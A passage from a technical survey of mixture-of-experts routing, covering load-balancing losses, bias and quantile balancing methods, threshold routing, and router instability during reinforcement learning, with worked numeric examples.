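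Falke and colleagues chose equal amounts of text so that balance and specialisation would not conflict, which is an important restriction. With two experts and a 90/10 mix of two languages, a clean division has a purity of 1 but a utilisation of only 0.6. A balanced router could send half of all tokens to expert A, all in the common language, and the other half to expert B, made up of 40% of all tokens in the common language and 10% in the rare one. Utilisation would then be 1 and purity 0.9, both high, even though four fifths of B's tokens are in the common language and the rare language has no expert of its own.

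### Does the loss make experts alike?

The balancing loss also changes which tokens train each router row. Under the language-modelling loss, a row learns only from tokens that go to its expert. But $P_i$ depends on the scores of all experts, so the balancing loss updates every row along the direction of every token. Ahrac and colleagues argue that this weakens the match between each row and its expert. They trained two models with a billion parameters from the same starting weights, one with the balancing loss and one with expert biases. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the biases.

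That comparison doesn't isolate the balancing loss, because the first model also used the z-loss, the penalty on large scores. In the formula above, the balancing loss's pushes on a token's scores sum to zero over the experts, so with plain gradient descent it can't shift all router rows the same way. In practice the cancellation is not exact, because AdamW rescales the updates. The z-loss can shift all the rows the same way, since its gradient has the same sign for every expert, so it may account for part of the similarity. Balancing losses also don't always have this effect. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports an average absolute similarity of only 0.15 in a baseline that used one.

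*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* provides more direct evidence. It measures the mutual information between a token's domain and its selected expert, which is zero if every domain uses the experts in the same proportions. Raising the loss coefficient from 0.01 to 0.08 and then 0.4 balanced the load better but removed more of this information each time. Even at 0.4, the loss balanced the load less well than either of two bias-based methods, and it preserved less of the information. So the choice of method mattered more here than in the tests by Falke and colleagues.

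#### Penalising overlap

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* that the balancing loss causes a second feedback loop. The loss makes the router send some tokens to experts that don't suit them. Training on those tokens makes the experts more alike, so the router's scores flatten and still more tokens go to the wrong experts.

Their remedy keeps the balancing loss and adds two terms. The first compares the outputs $u$ and $v$ of two experts selected for the same token and penalises the projection

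$$\frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\langle v, v\rangle}\, v,$$

the part of $u$ that points along $v$. It is zero if the outputs are at right angles. The second term rewards variance in the routing weights, so that an expert gets a high weight on some tokens and a low one on others.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 16 billion parameters and tested them on 11 benchmarks. The two extra terms reduced their measure of expert overlap by up to 45%, and the method scored best in over 85% of the 33 model-benchmark combinations. Adding the two terms hardly changed the load balance. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the three models, MaxVio was about 2.48 both with the balancing loss alone and with all three terms, and 6.14 with none of them.

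These results are better evidence that the other two loss terms help than that the balancing loss makes experts overlap. Guo and colleagues base the claim about overlap on a comparison between a model trained with only the balancing loss and one trained with none of the three terms. In their figures, the model with the balancing loss has better separated experts and more varied routing, but they conclude the opposite. The benchmark results fit their conclusion better, since the model with none of the terms outperformed the one with only the balancing loss.

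The first term also compares only experts that process the same token, so it doesn't penalise two identical experts that never run together. Lv and colleagues add that outputs can easily be at right angles to each other in a space with many dimensions, and that an expert can produce a large output for a token that doesn't suit it even if that output is at right angles to the others.

### Tying the router to the experts

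Lv and colleagues see the main problem elsewhere: a standard router has no direct information about what its experts can do. Their expert-router coupling loss, which they presented at ICLR 2026, provides some. It treats each router row as a stand-in for the tokens that go to its expert, adds a little noise, and feeds the result to all experts. Let $M_{ij}$ be the strength of expert $j$'s internal response to the stand-in for expert $i$. The loss adds a penalty whenever, for $j \neq i$,

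$$M_{ij} > \alpha M_{ii} \quad \text{or} \quad M_{ji} > \alpha M_{ii},$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and smaller values demand more specialisation. The first condition detects an expert that responds too strongly to another's tokens. The second detects an expert that responds too weakly to its own.

Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and $\alpha = 1$. A responds with strength 3 to its own stand-in and 4 to B's, while B responds with strength 5 to its own and 2 to A's. B adds nothing to the loss, but A responds more strongly to B's stand-in than to its own. The excess is 1, and dividing by the number of expert pairs, $2^2$, gives a loss of 0.25. Training can reduce the loss by changing either the router row or the expert.

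The coupling loss calculation uses only the router rows, so the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of tokens, and it slowed training by less than 1%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the coupling loss raised the MMLU score from 63.5 to 64.6 and the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 47.2 to 49.1. Lv and colleagues kept the standard balancing loss in all their runs, and adding the coupling loss left the load across experts almost unchanged.

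They also found that experts can specialise too much. The best $\alpha$ was 1 with 64 experts and 0.5 with 256, and stricter values made the models worse. Their explanation is that the eight experts selected for a token must together cover everything needed to process it, which is harder if there are few experts and each is narrow.

### Balancing by bias

The bias update of *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* balances the load without a loss. The layer selects the experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the router's score for expert $i$ after a sigmoid function, and $b_i$ is the expert bias. It then weights the experts' outputs by $s_i$ alone. After each batch, training code compares every expert's token count $c_i$ with the mean $\bar{c}$ and sets

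$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i).$$

The method lowers an overloaded expert's bias by a fixed step $u$ and raises an underloaded expert's bias by the same amount. No balancing gradient reaches the router. The update must use token counts from earlier batches, because adjusting the current batch by its own counts would let later tokens affect how earlier ones are processed.

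A bias shifts an expert's score by the same amount for every token, so the tokens with the weakest preference move first. Suppose expert A's score exceeds expert B's by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three tokens and falls short by 0.2 on a fourth. A gets three of the four. Once the biases favour B by slightly more than 0.1, only the third token moves, and each expert gets two.

With biases, MaxVio was 0.04 in both the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models. With a balancing loss, it was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger one. Perplexity was also slightly lower with biases, at 9.50 instead of 9.56 in the smaller model.

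The step size $u$ is hard to choose. If the scores require a correction of 0.2 between two experts, and each batch lowers one bias by $u$ and raises the other by $u$, the correction takes 1,000 batches at $u = 0.0001$, 100 at 0.001 and 10 at 0.01. But the sign rule always takes a full step, even if an expert is only one token over the mean. At 0.01, the gap between the two biases keeps changing by 0.02 per batch, and tokens near the border switch back and forth. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* reports poor early balance at 0.0001 and fluctuations late in training at 0.01, and uses 0.001. With softmax scores, a change in one expert's score affects all the others, so the paper makes the step proportional to the error. Falke and colleagues found that the strength of balancing stayed constant within a range of step sizes and that the method stopped working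 outside it.

Better balance doesn't reliably produce a better model. Qiu and colleagues obtained a perplexity of 8.080 with biases and 8.038 with the loss when both used the global batch. With biases that used only micro-batch counts, perplexity was 8.521. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) reports an average score on seven tasks of 0.643 with biases and 0.663 with the loss for a model with 10.3 billion parameters.

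Ahrac and colleagues removed the learned router. Each expert kept a running average of the hidden states it had processed, and each token went to the experts whose averages were most similar to its own hidden state, after adjustment by a bias. This produced the most even load in their comparison, with a MaxVio of 0.037, but perplexity was 2.6% higher than with a learned router with biases. The damage was greatest on the rarest tokens, because an average mainly reflects the common ones.

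### What equal load leaves open

None of these methods specifies what any expert should learn.

| | Load | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss per micro-batch | roughly equal in each small group, if the coefficient is large enough | leaves little room for division by domain |
| Balancing loss over the global batch | roughly equal overall, possibly uneven on each chip | allows division by domain but doesn't require it |
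| Overlap penalties | no guarantee of their own | separate experts that run together, on any feature |
| Expert-router coupling | no guarantee of its own | matches tokens to experts, whatever the experts have learned |
| Bias update | close to equal over recent batches, if the step size suits | leaves the division to the router, except for tokens near the border |

Teng and colleagues tried to strengthen experts that remain weak despite an equal load by giving more weight to those experts' training losses, without changing the routing rule. This raised the average score from 0.663 to 0.677. When they deliberately sent tokens to lower-ranked experts, the resulting increase in loss was 4.3% smaller than without the reweighting.

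Equal use of experts is the wrong target if the natural groups in the data differ in size. *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares several ways of dividing clusters of data among experts, using the losses of networks trained on each share. A balancing-loss coefficient large enough to prevent collapse reliably would also have suppressed the uneven division that suited the data, so the experiments used a much smaller one. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) fits 16 experts to artificial data from a known mixture. Without a penalty for unequal use, the fitted models used the equivalent of 6.1 and 3.8 experts in two tests, almost exactly the true numbers. The penalty could make training fail more often, even when the true groups were equal in size, presumably because 16 equally used experts don't match a mixture of about six.

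Some newer methods therefore separate the two aims. *Function Over Form* (2026) treats unequal load as a natural result of specialisation. It trains the router to reduce overlap between experts and uses copies of experts to spread the work evenly across the hardware. In *LoRA-Mixer*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) worked with small adapters for tasks such as medicine and mathematics, which resemble retain and forget adapters in form more than ordinary experts do. They found that the standard loss pushed the router to use all adapters equally, whatever the input, and added a term that makes its choice for each token more decisive. But they kept the pressure towards equal use, which wouldn't suit a forget adapter.

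## How does a quantile gate fix each module's share?

A quantile gate sets its threshold so that a chosen share of the data passes. It calculates this threshold directly from the scores, whereas loss-free bias updates approach their target in small steps. The share can be 3% as easily as 25%, so the method doesn't need equal loads. But the gate doesn't control which data passes, and the share is exact only for the scores used to calculate the threshold.

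### One expert and ten tokens

Suppose a router gives ten tokens the following scores for one expert:

0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.69, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40, 0.33, 0.21

If the expert should process 20% of the tokens, the gate sets the threshold at the third-highest score, 0.77, and lets through the two tokens that score above it. For a share of 50%, the threshold would be 0.55. In general, if $r$ of $T$ tokens should pass, the threshold $\beta$ is the $(r+1)$-th highest score, or the $1 - r/T$ quantile.

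Jianlin Su (苏剑林, 2026), in *MoE World Tour*, derives this rule by minimising

$$r\beta + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0,\, s_t - \beta),$$

where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$. Raising $\beta$ a little increases the first term at a rate of $r$ and reduces the second at a rate equal to the number of tokens above $\beta$. With $r = 2$, the slope is $2 - 5 = -3$ at a threshold of 0.6, because five tokens exceed it, and $2 - 1 = +1$ at 0.9. The minimum lies where exactly two tokens pass.

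Only the order of the scores matters, so the same two tokens would pass if every score doubled or rose by 5. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would let through six of the ten tokens at their original scores, and all ten if every score rose by 5.

A layer can give each expert a threshold of this kind. A token's scores may then exceed several thresholds or none, so the number of experts per token varies. If every expert's share is $K/E$, tokens still use $K$ experts on average.

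### Quantile Balancing for top-K routing

Most mixture-of-experts layers select exactly $K$ experts for every token. Whether a token goes to an expert then also depends on its scores for the other experts, so a threshold on one expert's scores isn't enough. Su solved this with Quantile Balancing. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses $z_{t,e}$ for the score of token $t$ for expert $e$, and $b_e$ for the expert's bias. The token's cutoff $\tau_t$ is the $(K+1)$-th highest value of $z_{t,e} + b_e$. An expert's value must exceed this cutoff for the expert to be selected.

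The margin $\tau_t - z_{t,e}$ is the bias that would just bring the expert up to the cutoff. If the expert's bias is larger than the margin, it gets the token. To give the expert a share of $K/E$ of the tokens, the method therefore sets

$$b_e \leftarrow \text{quantile}_{K/E}\{\tau_t - z_{t,e}\},$$

taken over all tokens in the batch. It then subtracts the average bias from all the biases, which doesn't affect the selection. As in the loss-free update, the biases don't change the output weights.

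We reuse the four tokens from the loss-free example, each of which goes to one of two experts. Both biases start at zero. Since $K/E = 1/2$, the quantile is the median.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | |
| B's score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Cutoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | |
| A's margin | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
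| B's margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

With the new biases of −0.2 and 0, A keeps the first two tokens and B gets the other two. A loss-free update with a step of 0.001 would need just over 50 batches to move the third token.

With two experts, one round of this calculation balances the batch. With more, each new bias changes the cutoffs used to calculate the other biases, so an exact solution generally takes several rounds. During training, Su runs only one round per batch, starting from the previous biases, which saves computation and avoids fitting a single batch too closely. The layer always selects experts for the current batch with the old biases and applies the new ones to the next batch.

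Su reports that the method quickly balanced even the first mixture-of-experts layer, which is often the hardest to balance. In layers that the loss-free update already balanced, the method usually had no significant advantage.

### The link to optimal assignment

Quantile Balancing comes from an assignment problem. Every token must get $K$ experts, every expert must get $r = TK/E$ tokens, and the total score must be as high as possible.

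Biases help because they don't affect which balanced assignment is best. Each expert appears exactly $r$ times in a balanced assignment, so biases change the total score of every such assignment by the same amount, $r\sum_e b_e$. Selecting the top $K$ biased scores for each token gives the highest biased total of any assignment. So if this selection is balanced, no other balanced assignment has a higher total of original scores. In the example, A keeps the tokens with scores of 0.6 and 0.3, for a total of 0.9. Any other pair would total at most 0.7.

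Neitemeier and colleagues prove that suitable biases always exist if $r$ is a whole number, although ties may leave a choice between equally good experts. Alternating between cutoffs and biases is a way to search for these biases.

An earlier method that Su builds on only capped each expert at $r$ tokens. Its corrections could lower an expert's score but never raise it. In Su's tests, this limited the load on busy experts but often failed to increase the load on rarely used ones, and balancing took much longer.

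The assignment is optimal only according to the router's scores, and a high total score doesn't guarantee a low training loss. If the router scores its experts inaccurately, balancing won't correct those scores.

### Balance over the data as a whole

*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returns to separate thresholds and lets the number of experts per token vary. The number also varies in an older method, expert choice, where each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens from the batch. This makes the load perfectly equal, but whether a token gets an expert depends on the other tokens in the batch, including later ones, which don't exist yet when a model is generating text.

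Expert Threshold routing replaces the competition within a batch with a moving average. If $q_i$ is the score that would let the target number of tokens in the current batch through to expert $i$, the threshold becomes

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \lambda \beta_i + (1-\lambda)\, q_i.$$

Sun and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.999, so each batch's own value has a weight of only 0.001 in the threshold. The threshold therefore stays almost constant from one batch to the next, while the load varies. An expert can receive far more tokens than usual from a batch full of code, as long as it receives fewer from other batches.

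In their largest test, Sun and colleagues trained a model with 2.4 billion parameters, about 560 million of which are used for each token, on 11.2 billion tokens of text. Each layer had 16 routed experts and one shared expert. Its cross-entropy loss was 2.620, compared with 2.687 for a model that sent each token to exactly one routed expert and used a balancing loss. The difference of 0.067 is equivalent to needing 1.6 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

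The moving average probably wasn't the source of this gain, since expert choice over 256,000 tokens at a time reached a loss of 2.621. Better balance doesn't seem to explain it either. In a smaller model that sent each token to one routed expert, the loss was 2.893 without balancing and 2.892 with a balancing loss. Expert Threshold routing and expert choice both let some tokens use more experts than others. The moving average makes this practical because the same rule works in training and when the model writes text.

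The loss also depended on how many tokens expert choice balanced the load over. In the smaller model, it was 2.910 when experts chose from 2,000 tokens and 2.845 when they chose from 8,000, with little change beyond that. Part of the difference arose because Sun and colleagues evaluated all these models with fixed thresholds, which poorly matched the selections made in training when the groups of tokens were small.

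### Quantiles across many chips

A large batch contains millions of tokens spread across many chips, so no single chip has all the scores. Su's compromise is to compute a quantile for each part of the batch and average the results, but this can give an expert a share far from its target. Suppose an expert should get 20% of the tokens. One chip has ten code tokens with scores from 0.90 to 0.99, in steps of 0.01, and another has ten prose tokens with scores from 0.00 to 0.09, in the same steps. The chips' separate thresholds are 0.97 and 0.07, which average to 0.52. All the code tokens and none of the prose tokens score above 0.52, so the expert gets 50% of the batch. The correct threshold for all 20 tokens is 0.95.

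The largest published use of Quantile Balancing is in Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, with 16 of 896 routed experts selected for each token. An expert's equal share is about 1.8% of the tokens. Kimi (2026), the model's developer, states that the method eliminated heuristic updates and a sensitive setting. According to Neitemeier and colleagues, each chip counts the margins in each of a series of bins, and the chips add up their counts. The result doesn't depend on how the batch is divided, but its precision depends on the bins' width. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that the loads reach equilibrium within a few steps.

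Kimi reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. That figure reflects combined changes to the architecture, training and data, so it is weak evidence for the balancing method's effect. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), which describes a 32-billion-parameter model for text and images, also lists quantile-balanced routing among several new components.

Neitemeier and colleagues represent each margin as a 16-bit number and compute the exact quantile of the whole batch in two passes. First, the chips count how many margins have each of the 256 possible values of the first eight bits, which narrows the search to one group. Then they do the same for the last eight bits within that group, which gives the exact value. For 48 layers with 256 experts each, the counts take up only 24 mebibytes per update.

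A bias applies to the whole batch, however, and can't correct each micro-batch separately. For that purpose Neitemeier and colleagues developed load-error injection. For each expert, they calculate the relative error

$$\rho_e = \frac{\text{load of expert } e}{\text{equal share}} - 1$$

within the micro-batch and add a multiple of it to the gradient of every token's score for that expert. Unlike the push from the standard balancing loss, this correction doesn't depend on the router's probabilities or on the errors of the other experts.

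The table gives results for a model with 7.5 billion parameters after 100 billion training tokens. The MaxVio figures are for the worst layer. Bits per byte measure how badly the model predicts text, here averaged over six benchmarks.

| | MaxVio, whole batch | MaxVio, micro-batch | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged quantiles | 0.92 | 5.96 | 0.678 |
| Exact quantiles | 0.74 | 5.38 | 0.657 |
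| Exact quantiles and balancing loss | 0.71 | 4.71 | 0.685 |
| Exact quantiles and load-error injection | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.676 |

Exact quantiles improved both balance and prediction. Load-error injection balanced the load further, but prediction was worse than with exact quantiles alone. In a longer comparison over 500 billion tokens, a normalised version of the injection reduced the micro-batch figure from 5.14 to 4.15 but raised the whole-batch figure from 0.44 to 0.63. Average accuracy rose from 48.25% to 48.56%, but Neitemeier and colleagues used only one model size and one random seed, so small differences like this may be due to chance.

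Load corrections can also destabilise training. With 256 experts and six selected per token, $\rho_e$ can't fall below −1 but can rise to almost 42. In early runs, unbounded corrections made the model's attention scores unstable, both with load-error injection and with the balancing loss. Neitemeier and colleagues therefore multiply all the errors in a layer by

$$\frac{\tanh(\xi)}{\xi}, \qquad \xi = \frac{\max_e |\rho_e|}{c},$$

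which keeps the largest correction below $c$ and preserves the proportions between experts. With $c = 1$, errors of 10 and −1 shrink to about 1 and −0.1.

### When scores move between updates

Even with exact quantiles, the busiest expert in the worst layer received 74% more than its share. One reason to expect such errors is that each bias is calculated from one batch and applied to the next, by which time the scores have changed.

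In the example with ten tokens, if all the scores rise by 0.2 while the threshold stays at 0.77, five tokens pass instead of two. If the scores fall by 0.2, none pass. A gate that uses the latest quantile corrects this after one batch, but its threshold also changes with every random difference between batches. A moving average reduces that noise but takes longer to correct the threshold. After $n$ updates, a fraction $\lambda^n$ of the original error remains. Su uses $\lambda = 0.9$ for separate thresholds, and at that value it would take nine updates to bring the number of passing tokens down from five to three. With the 0.999 that Sun and colleagues use, it would take 916.

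Top-K routing limits the damage because a token always gets $K$ experts and an equal rise in all its scores changes nothing. With separate thresholds, the total amount of computation can change too. Su points out that if all scores are positive and the thresholds start at zero, every token activates every expert in the first step. Estimating the first threshold from the expected spread of the scores avoids this. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, an expert that should get one token in 16 needs a threshold of about $1.53\sigma$. Sun and colleagues found instead that inaccurate early thresholds left most experts with too few tokens, so they used expert choice for the first 4,000 steps while the averages settled.

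Experiments with stepwise biases also show the effect of delay. In the small models that Hernanz trained with Muon, making the bias update four times faster removed most of the first layer's overload after the early phase of training. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* reports a test in which the training data switched abruptly from books to code. Its method changes each bias in proportion to the load error. The resulting biases fitted the old data most closely, so the loads were the most even before the switch but briefly became uneven just after it. With 64 experts, the method then recovered to a MaxVio of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for the loss-free update. The experiments didn't include Quantile Balancing, but a quantile gate would probably show a similar burst of imbalance because it also fits its threshold to the old data.

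### The right amount of the wrong data

A quantile gate lets through the same share whether its scores are random or perfect. Good scores can't correct a wrong target share. Suppose an expert for medical text has a target of 10%, and the router always scores medical text above everything else.

| Medical text in the data | Text that passes | Medical text that reaches the expert | Medical share of the expert's text |
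|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | all | 100% |
| 30% | 10% | one third | 100% |
| 2% | 10% | all | 20% |

The load is on target in all three cases, so MaxVio wouldn't reveal the problem. Updating the threshold wouldn't help either, because each update restores the 10% share. A quota for hacks would have the same weakness whenever the hack rate changed.

Meeting a target can also mean overriding the router's preferences. Hernanz cites an audit of released models that found the biases excluded the highest-scoring expert for most tokens in some layers of Kimi K3. The same happened in Kimi K2 and GLM-5, but almost never in DeepSeek-V3. These models differ in many ways, so it isn't clear whether quantile-based biases override the router more often than other biases.

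Such reassignments may damage what the experts have already learned. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* continued training OLMoE, an open model, on code. MaxVio was 5.83 without balancing and about 1 with the two bias-based methods. All versions predicted code equally well. But with the biases, perplexity on the older training data was higher (7.36 to 7.39, compared with 7.23 without balancing) and the MMLU score was lower (46%, compared with 50%). The paper suggests that the biases sent code to experts that had specialised in other subjects, and that training on the code overwrote some of their knowledge.

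## Do expert routers stay stable under reinforcement learning?

Expert routers often become unstable under reinforcement learning unless the training algorithm corrects for changes in routing. The training text changes with every update, because the policy generates it. The router may also send the same token to different experts during generation and training. Several groups have seen rewards collapse under these conditions. Some methods prevent the collapse, but that doesn't show that the experts keep what they learned in pretraining, which hardly anyone has measured. Most of the experiments use versions of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers with 128 experts each and selects eight experts per token in each layer.

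### The same token, different experts

Reinforcement learning systems usually run two programs. An inference engine generates the answers, and a training engine recomputes their probabilities and updates the parameters. The two engines round numbers differently, so their results differ slightly even with identical parameters. A router can amplify these differences. If it picks eight experts for each token, and the eighth and ninth have scores of 1.2001 and 1.2000, an error of 0.0002 can swap them, so the ninth expert processes the token instead of the eighth.

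In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the training and inference engines choose different experts for the same token. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with the inference engine, then passed the answers through the training engine. For a given token and layer, the engines chose different experts about 10% of the time, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Tokens whose probability differed between the engines by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in Qwen3-8B, a model without experts.

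Model updates seem to change even more expert selections than differences between the two engines do. Engineers often split a large batch of answers into mini-batches and update the model after each, so an older version of the model wrote the answers in the later mini-batches. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that one update changed about 10% of the experts selected for the same answer. That is about 38 of the 8 × 48 = 384 selections the routers make per token, whereas the two engines in Ma and colleagues' comparison disagreed in only about six layers per token. In asynchronous systems, which keep writing answers while training continues, the answers can come from even older versions of the model.

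### How a small update can look large

The full GRPO objective uses the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

For a token with advantage $\hat{A}$, the objective is

$$\min\big(w_t \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big).$$

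With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes 1.2 in a successful answer or falls below 0.8 in a failed one.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.30 when expert A processes it. An update would raise this to 0.31, a ratio of 1.03, if A still processed the token. But the update also moves A's router score from just above expert B's to just below it, so B processes the token instead and its probability falls to 0.18, a ratio of 0.6. The parameters have hardly changed, yet the policy appears to have moved a long way. If the answer failed, clipping removes the token from the update. If it succeeded, the token counts for only 0.6 of its normal weight. A switch that raises the probability from 0.18 to 0.30 gives a ratio of 1.67. Clipping then removes the token if the answer succeeded, and the token counts for 1.67 times its normal weight if the answer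 failed.

Much the same team as in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the ratio into two factors. Write $\mu$ for the inference engine's probabilities, $\pi$ for the training engine's, and $e$ for the experts selected in each case:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid e)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e^{\mu}_{\text{old}})} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e^{\mu}_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{difference between engines}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid e)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{change since sampling}}.$$

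A changed expert set can distort either factor. The distortion also undermines an approximation that most algorithms rely on. The reward is given for the whole answer, so the exact correction is the product of all the answer's token ratios. Token-level algorithms in effect use a sum instead, because $\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$ when every $\delta_t$ is small. For ratios of 1.01 and 1.02, the product is 1.0302 and the approximation gives 1.03. For ratios of 0.6 and 1.67, the product is about 1.00 but the approximation gives 1.27.

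The masks of gradient routing don't cause such jumps by themselves, since they leave the forward path unchanged.

### One ratio for the whole answer

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean over the answer:

$$s = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log w_t\Big).$$

*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that the geometric mean of the token ratios, $s$, stays stable even if 10% of tokens switch experts, because jumps in opposite directions cancel. For example, ratios of 0.6 and 1.67 average to about 1. This holds only if the jumps do cancel. If 100 tokens in a 1,000-token answer had ratios of 0.6 and the rest had ratios of 1, $s$ would be 0.95, far outside GSPO's clipping limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004. Even one token with a ratio of 0.6 would lower $s$ to 0.9995, which is still below the lower limit, and GSPO would drop the whole answer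 if its advantage were negative.

In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, GSPO's clipping discarded roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO's, but GSPO still learned more from the same amount of computation. The clipping may be the main reason GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B that removed the sequence-level weights and kept only the clipping. The learning curves mostly overlapped with those of the full method.

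GSPO has low overhead because it doesn't need to store routing decisions, but it learns less precisely. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that a single ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit and that narrow limits can slow learning.

### Measuring router drift

GSPO makes training less sensitive to changes in routing but doesn't track them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, do so with a router-shift ratio. For each token, they take the $K$ experts $e_1, \dots, e_K$ that the old router selected in each of the $L$ layers and compare their old and new routing probabilities:

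$$\gamma_t = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\log r^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}}(e_k) - \log r^{(\ell)}_{\text{old}}(e_k)\big|\Big).$$

A value of 1 means no change. If the probability of every selected expert fell by 20%, $\gamma_t$ would be 0.8.

During 400 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems, the average router-shift ratio fell slightly, staying at about 0.98 or above in the plots. The share of tokens with a ratio below 0.8 grew, but reached at most about 1%. Over the same period, the importance ratios became erratic, with sharp spikes, and clipping came in bursts. The reward collapsed late in training. A few badly affected tokens could have caused the collapse, but the router drift could also be a symptom of a policy that was changing too fast for other reasons.

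Router drift can't be the only cause of such training collapses. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports them in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that have no expert routing. In one of these models, it happened even with stricter clipping.

The router-shift ratio also misses the near-ties described above. If an expert's probability falls from 0.0501 to 0.0500 and it drops from eighth to ninth place, a different expert runs but the ratio barely changes. The swap can affect the ratio only indirectly, if the new expert's output changes the routing in later layers.

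### Router-Shift Policy Optimization

Router-Shift Policy Optimization (RSPO) uses the router-shift ratio to reduce the weight of tokens whose routing has drifted:

$$\tilde{w}_t = w_t \cdot \text{sg}\big(\max(\gamma_t,\, 0.8)\big).$$

A token with $w_t = 1.1$ and $\gamma_t = 0.9$ gets an adjusted ratio of 0.99. If $\gamma_t$ were 0.3, the floor would raise it to 0.8 and the adjusted ratio would be 0.88. Floors of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, while a floor of 0.2 suppressed too many tokens and slowed learning.

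Without the stop-gradient operator, training could improve the objective by changing the router's probabilities instead of improving the answers. In a small model, removing the operator caused a collapse after about 40 steps.

Zhang and colleagues added the weight to Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization (GMPO), which clips the token ratios before taking their geometric mean. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

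| | Five mathematics benchmarks | Three code benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.2 | 74.3 |
| GRPO | 71.5 | 70.7 |
| GSPO | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| GMPO | 76.4 | 82.5 |
| RSPO (GMPO with the router-shift weight) | 77.1 | 85.2 |

The router-shift weight added 0.7 points in mathematics and 2.7 in code, so most of the improvement over GRPO came from GMPO. The gain in code is also uncertain because most of it comes from LiveCodeBench, where the score rose from 64.7 to 70.5. All five scores on this benchmark lie within 0.1 points of a multiple of 1/17, which suggests that the test set is very small and that the increase could come from solving one more problem.

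RSPO reduced training throughput by 20.8% compared with GMPO. It also needs about 1.5 GiB of extra memory per device for a million tokens.

An earlier paper by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) has the same title, the same mathematics scores and all but one of the same authors, so the two are clearly versions of one work and don't count as independent evidence. The 2026 version adds the code benchmarks. It also applies the router-shift weight before clipping, whereas the 2025 version applies it afterwards to avoid interfering with the clipping. Suppose a token in a successful answer has an importance ratio of 1.3 and a router-shift weight of 0.8, and the upper limit is 1.2. If clipping comes first, the token drops out of the update, but if weighting comes first, the ratio falls to 1.04 and the token stays in. Since the mathematics scores are identical, it isn't clear which order produced them.

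### Replaying the experts

Routing replay prevents the mismatch directly. In the version by Ma and colleagues, called Rollout Routing Replay or R3, the inference engine records the set of experts $\mathcal{T}_{\text{roll}}$ that it selects for each token. The training engine must then use the same set, but calculates the weights from its own current scores:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{roll}}} e^{z_j}}, \qquad i \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{roll}}.$$

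In the example with experts A and B, training would keep using A, and the ratio would be 1.03 instead of 0.6.

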